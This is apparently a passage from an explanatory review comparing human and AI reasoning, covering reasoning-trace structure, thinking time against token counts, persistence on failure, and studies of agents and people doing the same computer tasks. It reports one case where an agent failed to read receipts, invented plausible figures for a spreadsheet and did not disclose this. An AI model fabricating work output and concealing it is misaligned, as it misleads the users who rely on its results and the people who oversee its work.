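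$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(e, c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}}{-\ln p(e, c)}$$

where $p(e)$ is the share of traces with the element, $p(c)$ is the share with correct answers, and $p(e, c)$ is the share with both. Suppose 40% of traces show selective attention, 50% are correct, and 30% are both. Chance would predict 20%, so the NPMI is positive, at 0.34.

In the large collection of model traces, models most often began with forward chaining, or working towards an answer. It came first in 36% of algorithmic problems and 45% of diagnosis problems. The successful graphs for both kinds of problem began with selective attention, or picking out what mattered. Li and colleagues compare this to research on physics problems, in which experts represented a problem by its underlying principles and novices by its surface features.

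But this difference is mostly between typical and successful models, not between models and people. In case analyses, the typical human and model graphs both begin with logical coherence and have selective attention among their first three elements. On story problems, the successful human and model graphs both begin with forward chaining. Overall, the successful human and model graphs share five of their seven elements, perhaps because solving the problems requires those elements.

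### Prompting models with a successful structure

Li and colleagues next tested whether giving a model the successful structure would improve its answers. They extracted a graph for each of 11 problem types, wrote out its elements and links as text, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the text into instructions. For dilemmas, for example, the instructions are to isolate the conflicting values and constraints, then build up the considerations and generate alternatives, and then examine the decisive details while checking that the conclusion is consistent.

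They put these instructions before the problem and tested 15 models on 50 problems of each type. Half were problems the model had originally answered correctly, so the test could also detect whether the instructions lowered accuracy. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
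| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five least accurate | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

For the strongest models, the gain on ill-structured problems ranged from 2.0 points for design problems to 18.8 for dilemmas. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the weakest, lost 13.1 points overall. Li and colleagues suggest that the smallest models could not follow a plan with several phases while also solving the problem.

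The gain doesn't show that the stronger models began to reason more like people. The structures came from successful model traces, so the prompts contained nothing from the human transcripts. Li and colleagues also report no control prompt, such as equally long instructions with the steps in a different order. Longer, more careful instructions might have helped regardless of their structure. The gain was largest on the dilemmas, which also had the longest prompt, at 1,215 words.

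Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers used to grade open-ended problems, so guided answers may have scored better partly because they had become more like Claude's.

Even with these problems fixed, better accuracy would show only that the steps are useful. The experiment does suggest that the stronger models could take steps they usually skipped, so they probably skipped them out of habit rather than because of a fixed limit.

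### Thinking time and reasoning length

How long a problem takes is a cruder measure, but it needs no labels. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues at MIT compared people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought. The published version (2025) covers seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the most demanding was ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

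Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compare the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people take to solve the same problems. The correlation averages 0.57 among problems of the same kind, so reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation between kinds of problem is 0.97, but it rests on only seven averages.

This is complexity equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense, so it doesn't prove a shared procedure. The match is more convincing when it extends to details. Hu and Wang found such a detail in arithmetic, where carrying made people significantly slower when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern in its token counts, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b reproduced it less well.

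Part of such a match could come from reading, since longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead to longer replies from models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controls for prompt length in problems that ask for the most likely explanation. Prompt length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times, but gpt-oss-120b's token counts still tracked those times after the analysis removed its effect. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar match for online content moderation decisions, but explicitly draws no conclusion about whether people and models share a procedure.

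Reasoning models do not always write more on problems that take people longer. In tests with made-up words, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer, but its results do not support the same pattern across reasoning models in general. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result, even though the second task has an extra step.

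Some critics doubt that the length of a model's reasoning text reflects effort. Hu and Wang cite Vankov and colleagues, who found that gpt-oss-120b wrote at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting barely affected accuracy on five of six tasks. Hu and Wang found that the match with human times also stayed the same at low, medium and high effort. They take this to suggest that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. However, changing the setting was a weak test of this, because it hardly changed the length of the reasoning in most tasks.

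A stronger result concerns distillation, in which engineers train one model to imitate another's written reasoning. In work that Hu and Wang cite, the trained models wrote long chains of thought, but the average correlation between the length of those chains and human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. A model can evidently learn to write like a person thinking through a problem without learning to write more where people need more time.

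### Knowing when to give up

People and reasoning models can find the same problems hard and still respond to difficulty in opposite ways. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones. The reasoning models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

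Suppose people spend one minute on an easy puzzle and four on a hard one, on average. On the hard one, those who succeed might take five minutes, while many of the others give up after three. A model could also write four times as much about the hard puzzle, but write the most when it fails. Its average would follow the human average closely, even though it handled failure differently.

The records of people's actions fit this explanation. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Some people evidently stopped early, while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang allowed for the traces' length. So a model can write more hedging words without stopping sooner, and these words aren't a reliable sign of the self-monitoring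 that makes a person give up.

Results from the other tasks are less clear. The pattern was similar but weaker for intuitive reasoning. For problems about relations between items, longer attempts succeeded more often in both groups when Wang analysed them separately, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model was also recorded only once per problem, so the data can't show whether a model writes more when it fails a problem than when it solves the same problem. Giving up early isn't always wise. Extra thought takes people time and effort, whereas the models' training may have given them little reason to stop.

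### Useful for training, hard to read

If written reasoning helped a model because it resembled human thought, the most helpful text might also be the easiest for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found the opposite. They trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of text:

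- DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, kept only where its answer was correct
- summaries of that reasoning, of under 100 words
- explanations of that reasoning, written afterwards
- correct steps that a program had extracted from the passage.

Training on DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate answers in three of the four models. The program's correct steps were much less useful for training.

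Bhambri and colleagues then showed each kind of text to 25 people, who rated five examples. The original reasoning scored 3.46 on a five-point scale for whether readers could follow each step without confusion, while the program's steps scored 4.84. Readers found the original reasoning the most mentally demanding, rating it 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the program's steps. The summaries and explanations were much easier to follow than the original reasoning.

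This study covers only one set of questions, and the original reasoning was probably more tiring to read because it was much longer than the summaries. The study is still good evidence that a text can help train a model without being clear to a person. It is weaker evidence about whether the text resembles human thought, because people thinking aloud also repeat themselves, make false starts and leave sentences unfinished. Bhambri and colleagues compared the model's raw reasoning with tidy alternatives. To test resemblance more fairly, researchers could ask readers to rate raw transcripts of people solving the same questions.

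## Tools and whole trajectories: agents and people doing the same work

A bookkeeper entering receipts into a spreadsheet will probably look at each one and type in the amount, while an agent may write a program that reads them all. Both could be accurately described as finding the receipts, extracting the amounts and saving the file. Whether they worked in the same way depends on how much activity counts as one step, so anyone comparing whole recordings has to decide that first.

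### Cutting a recording into steps

Wang, Shao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). They hired 48 people through the freelancing site Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks, and recorded their mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. Four agents did the same tasks, producing another 64 recordings. The raw recordings were hard to compare. Human recordings averaged 981 actions, even after the researchers merged runs of keystrokes, while agent recordings averaged only 34, partly because an agent can type a whole file in one action.

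The researchers turned each recording into a shorter list of steps, then compared the lists:

1. A program compares consecutive screenshots and cuts the recording where the picture changes sharply, for example when someone moves from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model merges neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose. Widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders become one step, formatting the sheet.
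3. The model writes a goal for each step and groups the steps under broader goals, up to the whole task.
4. To compare two recordings, the model pairs steps that have the same purpose, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand.

The match between recordings $A$ and $B$ is the share of all their steps that have a partner:

$$\text{match} = \frac{m_A + m_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in a recording, and $m$ is the number of those steps that match a step in the other recording. A second measure, order preservation, is the share of matched steps that come in the same order in both recordings.

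Suppose the bookkeeper finds the receipts, enters the amounts, checks the total and saves the file. The agent does the same but skips the check. Three steps in each recording have a partner in the other, so six of the seven steps match (86%), and they come in the same order. If we split "enter the amounts" into smaller steps, the bookkeeper repeatedly opens a receipt, reads the amount and types it into a cell, while the agent installs a package, writes a script and runs it. The match within this step is zero, although the recordings haven't changed.

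### Sixteen tasks at work

The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, routine computation, writing and design, and ranged from matching invoices to designing a company's landing page. People could use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, the commercial agent Manus, and OpenHands, an open-source programming scaffold run separately with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps and kept them in the same order 99.8% of the time. The match varies with the pairs included:

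| Recordings compared | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| Any person and any agent | 74.6% |
| A person working without AI and an agent that reached the end | 84.4% |
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |

An agent that didn't get stuck matched a person about as well as two people matched each other. Agents matched each other less well, largely because they got stuck at different points.

The tasks themselves probably account for much of this agreement. Nobody can make slides about an analysis before doing the analysis, so the shared order is weak evidence of human-like reasoning, as it was for the letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The researchers tested the match against a chance level of 50%. A more demanding baseline would be a list of steps written from the instructions alone. The match was lower for more open-ended tasks. It was 90.0% for engineering and 80.3% for writing, but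 72.1% for design, which was not significantly above 50%. On the design tasks, people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while agents concentrated on code.

A match can also include steps that one side only pretended to do. One agent had to copy figures from images of receipts but failed to extract them, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning this in its reasoning. In such cases, the labelling model often restated the user's instructions, describing the step as writing a script to extract the data. Inventing the figures and copying them would then get the same label.

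Agents and people differed much more in their methods than in their broad steps. Agents used programs 93.8% of the time, even for slides and logos. Within the broad steps that both shared, Wang and colleagues found that agents matched 34.9% of the smaller steps when the person had also used a program, but only 7.1% when the person had not. How low 34.9% is remains hard to judge, because there is no corresponding figure for two people who both used programs. They might not match each other much better.

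People also reread the instructions during long tasks, which agents typically did not do. Wang and colleagues suggest that people do this because they forget details or want to check what the next step requires to avoid a false assumption. An agent has less need to reread if its scaffold keeps the instructions in the prompt, although agents can drift from a plan even when it is in the prompt.

People scored 84.6% on average on automatic checks of their work, and agents scored 47.3%. The study dates from 2025, and one of its agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. No published study seems to have repeated the 16 tasks with stronger agents.

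### The same comparison at several levels

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication, but it uses different recordings and compares them at four levels of detail. Eight sighted people, eight blind people and an agent did 30 everyday computer tasks. The agent did them once with its normal view of the screen and once with a screen reader, software that reads the screen's contents aloud.

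The lowest level records only the type of input, such as a click or a key press. The second records what the input did, such as moving to a button. The third has 14 methods, including "open", "edit" and "search", and the top level has goals. Someone who adds page numbers through several menus and someone who uses a shortcut therefore differ at the second level but share a method. The scores below compare how often the same labels, and the same runs of two or three labels, occur in each recording. Identical patterns would score 100.

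| Recordings compared | Types of input | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with each other | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| Agent with sighted people | 42.8 | 73.5 |
| Blind people with each other | 93.8 | 71.4 |
| Screen-reader agent with blind people | 88.7 | 70.7 |

At the level of methods, each agent was almost as similar to its human group as the people in that group were to each other. But blind and sighted people had a similarity score of 72.5 at this level, even though they used very different inputs. We would therefore expect a score in the low seventies from any two competent users doing these tasks, and they could still differ greatly in how they decided what to do.

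The screen-reader agent's score of 88.7 is less impressive than it looks because keyboard-only input has just two types at the lowest level, ordinary key presses and shortcuts, so recordings of people and agents will look alike. A finer level isn't necessarily a stricter test if its labels are too broad to capture differences in behaviour. For example, the agent almost never muted the screen reader, whereas blind people did so about three times in every 100 actions.

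Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also found that agents usually reached the same final goal as people but left out side goals, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. They counted 45 different goals for the ordinary agent and 86 for sighted people. This comparison is unfair to the agent because the eight people made 240 recordings and the agent made 30, and more recordings usually contain more different goals. The average per recording is better evidence, and it was 1.17 goals for the screen-reader agent and about 1.5 for people. However, the ordinary agent checked its results more often than sighted people did.

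### Programmers and coding agents

The most direct comparison for programmers is the engineering part of Wang and colleagues' study. Its four tasks were to report how much of a program its tests cover, get a database running, repair a development environment and update some documentation. Engineering had the highest match between people and agents of any category, at 90.0%, but also the largest gap in results. People scored 91.7% on the automatic checks, while agents averaged 25.0%. The agents chose roughly the right steps but had trouble carrying them out, often getting stuck configuring software or launching a server.

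Coding agents have improved a lot since then. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) examined 143,209 attempts to repair real software, made with 117 models. The study included no people, but its results show why a comparison with programmers would have to specify the scaffold. The table gives the share of edits or file reads that used each method.

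| Model and scaffold | Edits with a built-in tool | Edits with a Python script | Reads with a built-in tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, general command-line scaffold | 37.0% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.5, general command-line scaffold | 0.5% | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding scaffolds. The same Opus model reads nearly every file through a dedicated tool in one scaffold and hardly any that way in the other. The model also affects tool use, because GPT-5.5 made most of its edits with scripts even when it had an editing tool in Codex.

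Changing a setting can also make an agent behave in a way that would look like greater conscientiousness in a person. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest level to the highest, the share of runs in which it looked over the state of its work after the final edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

Coding agents also differ too much from each other to be treated as one kind of worker. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and solved almost the same share of problems. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of working style, such as the number of actions or how often the agent ran tests. When they split one agent's runs in half, the two halves differed this much only 6.4% of the time.

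### What stays with the model

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined what stays the same about an agent when its scaffold changes. They collected 345,667 published trajectories, discarded unsuitable runs, and kept at most 30 from each combination of model, task and scaffold. They analysed the remaining 27,803, which came from 80 models and 50 scaffolds.

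They measured 318 features of each run, including how often a step that evaluated something led to a step with planning, and how often the model wrote "we". For each feature they fitted the equation

$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{scaffold}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e$$

where $y$ is the feature's value in one run, $\mu$ is a baseline, the next three terms are the contributions of the task, the scaffold and the model, and $e$ is what remains. They subtracted the estimated contributions of the task and scaffold. Then they kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, reasonably consistent across tasks, and different between models. A factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced these to six traits:

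| Trait | What a high-scoring model does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Announces its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
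| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

These traits follow the model, but partly because Zhao and colleagues' method removed each scaffold's average effect and kept only features that tell models apart. Their study therefore doesn't list the traits that follow the scaffold. Badertdinov and Golubev identify some of these, finding that the way an agent opens and edits files depends heavily on its scaffold. Together, the two studies suggest that a model keeps its phrasing and its habit of announcing plans when its scaffold changes, but not its way of handling files.

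The trait names sound more human than what they measure. A model is called "responsible" if it uses cooperative words, and "planful" if it states its next move, whether or not it keeps to any plan. The labels for planning and analysis are also unreliable. A language model assigned them, and in a check of 56 steps it agreed only weakly with a human annotator ($\kappa = 0.30$, where 0 is chance). It found planning in 22 steps, while the annotator found it in 11. This problem doesn't affect the four traits based on word counts.

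The corpus included no people, so it can show that models have consistent styles but not that those styles resemble human personalities. One comparison with people suggests that they differ. People's answers to personality questionnaires correlate at about 0.30 with matching behaviour. For the models, the correlation between the energetic trait and self-reported extraversion was 0.07, and no matched pair had a statistically significant correlation.

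### Do tools and senses explain the differences?

Agents and people may work differently because they have different tools and see the screen differently. Screen readers provide good evidence for this. Blind people needed 2.9 times as many actions as sighted people, and the agent needed 3.0 times as many with a screen reader as without one. In both cases, many of the extra actions produced no recorded change on the screen. Much of the difference between users' recordings therefore comes from how they access the screen.

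An agent also completes fewer tasks when its access is restricted. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), the source of these recordings, reports that an agent completed 78.3% of tasks normally, 41.67% when limited to a keyboard and 28.3% when it had to use a screen magnifier.

New tools change how people work too. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who used AI for a single part of the task matched 76.8% of the steps taken by people working without it. Those who handed the whole task to AI matched only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output. They may also have already been less skilled. Even so, a person using an AI tool can work less like other people than an agent does, at least when we compare broad steps.

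But tools and senses don't explain everything. All the agents in that study could click and type, but they still wrote programs for nearly every task. The agent that invented receipts could evidently read the real ones well enough but hadn't gone about the task in the right way. When the researchers put a human workflow in the prompt, it looked at the receipts one by one, extracted the figures and completed the task correctly. This is only a single case.

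Agents have kept using programs as they have become better at using screens. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compared the two approaches on 440 tasks. The best agent that worked only through the screen, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1%, while the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 48.2%. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), an agent free to use both approaches issued commands in 92.0% of tasks, although commands made up only 40.7% of its actions.

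Mixing browsing with code can look quite human. In a run from *OS-Helix* (2026), the agent opened some course material in a browser, found a pattern in the addresses of the lecture files, and wrote a loop to download the rest, as a student who could program might well do.

### The same screens and the same taps

An experiment with mobile apps comes closer to holding tools and senses constant. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2026) gave ten people and two models tasks in a language-learning app and a travel-booking app. Both groups saw one screen at a time and described where they would tap and why. A researcher then showed the people the next screen, and a second AI agent did the same for the models.

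| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps in completed tasks | 10.37 | 7.56 | 7.50 |
| Average number of confusing points mentioned | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

People took longer routes partly because they explored. One participant looking for a podcast about German tried "live" and then "review" before "explore", where the podcasts were. She said that, as a new user, she wanted to see what each option contained anyway. People also misremembered where things were. Another participant looked for the weekly goal under "learning plan" because she thought she had seen it there.

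Differences in tools or eyesight don't explain either behaviour, but the scaffold gave the models two other advantages. It kept every earlier screen and decision in the prompt, and it told the models to list all plausible options and rate them before choosing. With an earlier, simpler prompt, the model's choices were mostly random, and it once tapped an advertisement for unlocking more courses. The short routes therefore show how a model behaves when it has a complete record and is told to compare its options. A different prompt could have made it wander more than people do.

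Zhong and colleagues also asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they went through the app. The ratings predicted where people had trouble, although the models didn't show that confusion themselves. A designer could use these ratings to find problems in an app even though the model's route through it wasn't like a person's.

### Choosing a tool is part of the reasoning

Setting tools aside entirely would be a mistake when comparing agents with people, because choosing a tool takes thought. A bookkeeper who would type in the amounts from five receipts might look for a program to handle five thousand, after weighing the time it would take to learn one against the time it would save. Researchers who treat the tool only as a difference in equipment leave this decision out of the comparison.

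Two of Wang and colleagues' recordings show how hard such choices are to interpret. One person tried to extract the figures from the receipts with a program, but gave up on it when the results were poor. The ChatGPT agent started a design in Figma, a visual design tool, spent many steps working out how to use it, and went back to writing code. Although the person moved away from code and the agent returned to it, both dropped a tool that was working badly, so they may have been following a similar rule with different skills.

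The keystrokes that follow such a choice are weak evidence about reasoning, since the tool mostly determines them. The choice itself is more informative, but each of the 16 tasks had a fixed amount of work, so nobody could see how much work it would take for a person or an agent to switch. Researchers could give agents and people who can program the same tools and vary the number of receipts from two to several thousand. If both switched from reading to scripting as the number grew, at points that reflected how fast each could read receipts and write code, that would be good evidence that they weigh effort in a similar way. An agent that wrote a script for two receipts, and invented the amounts when the script failed, would not be weighing effort in this way.
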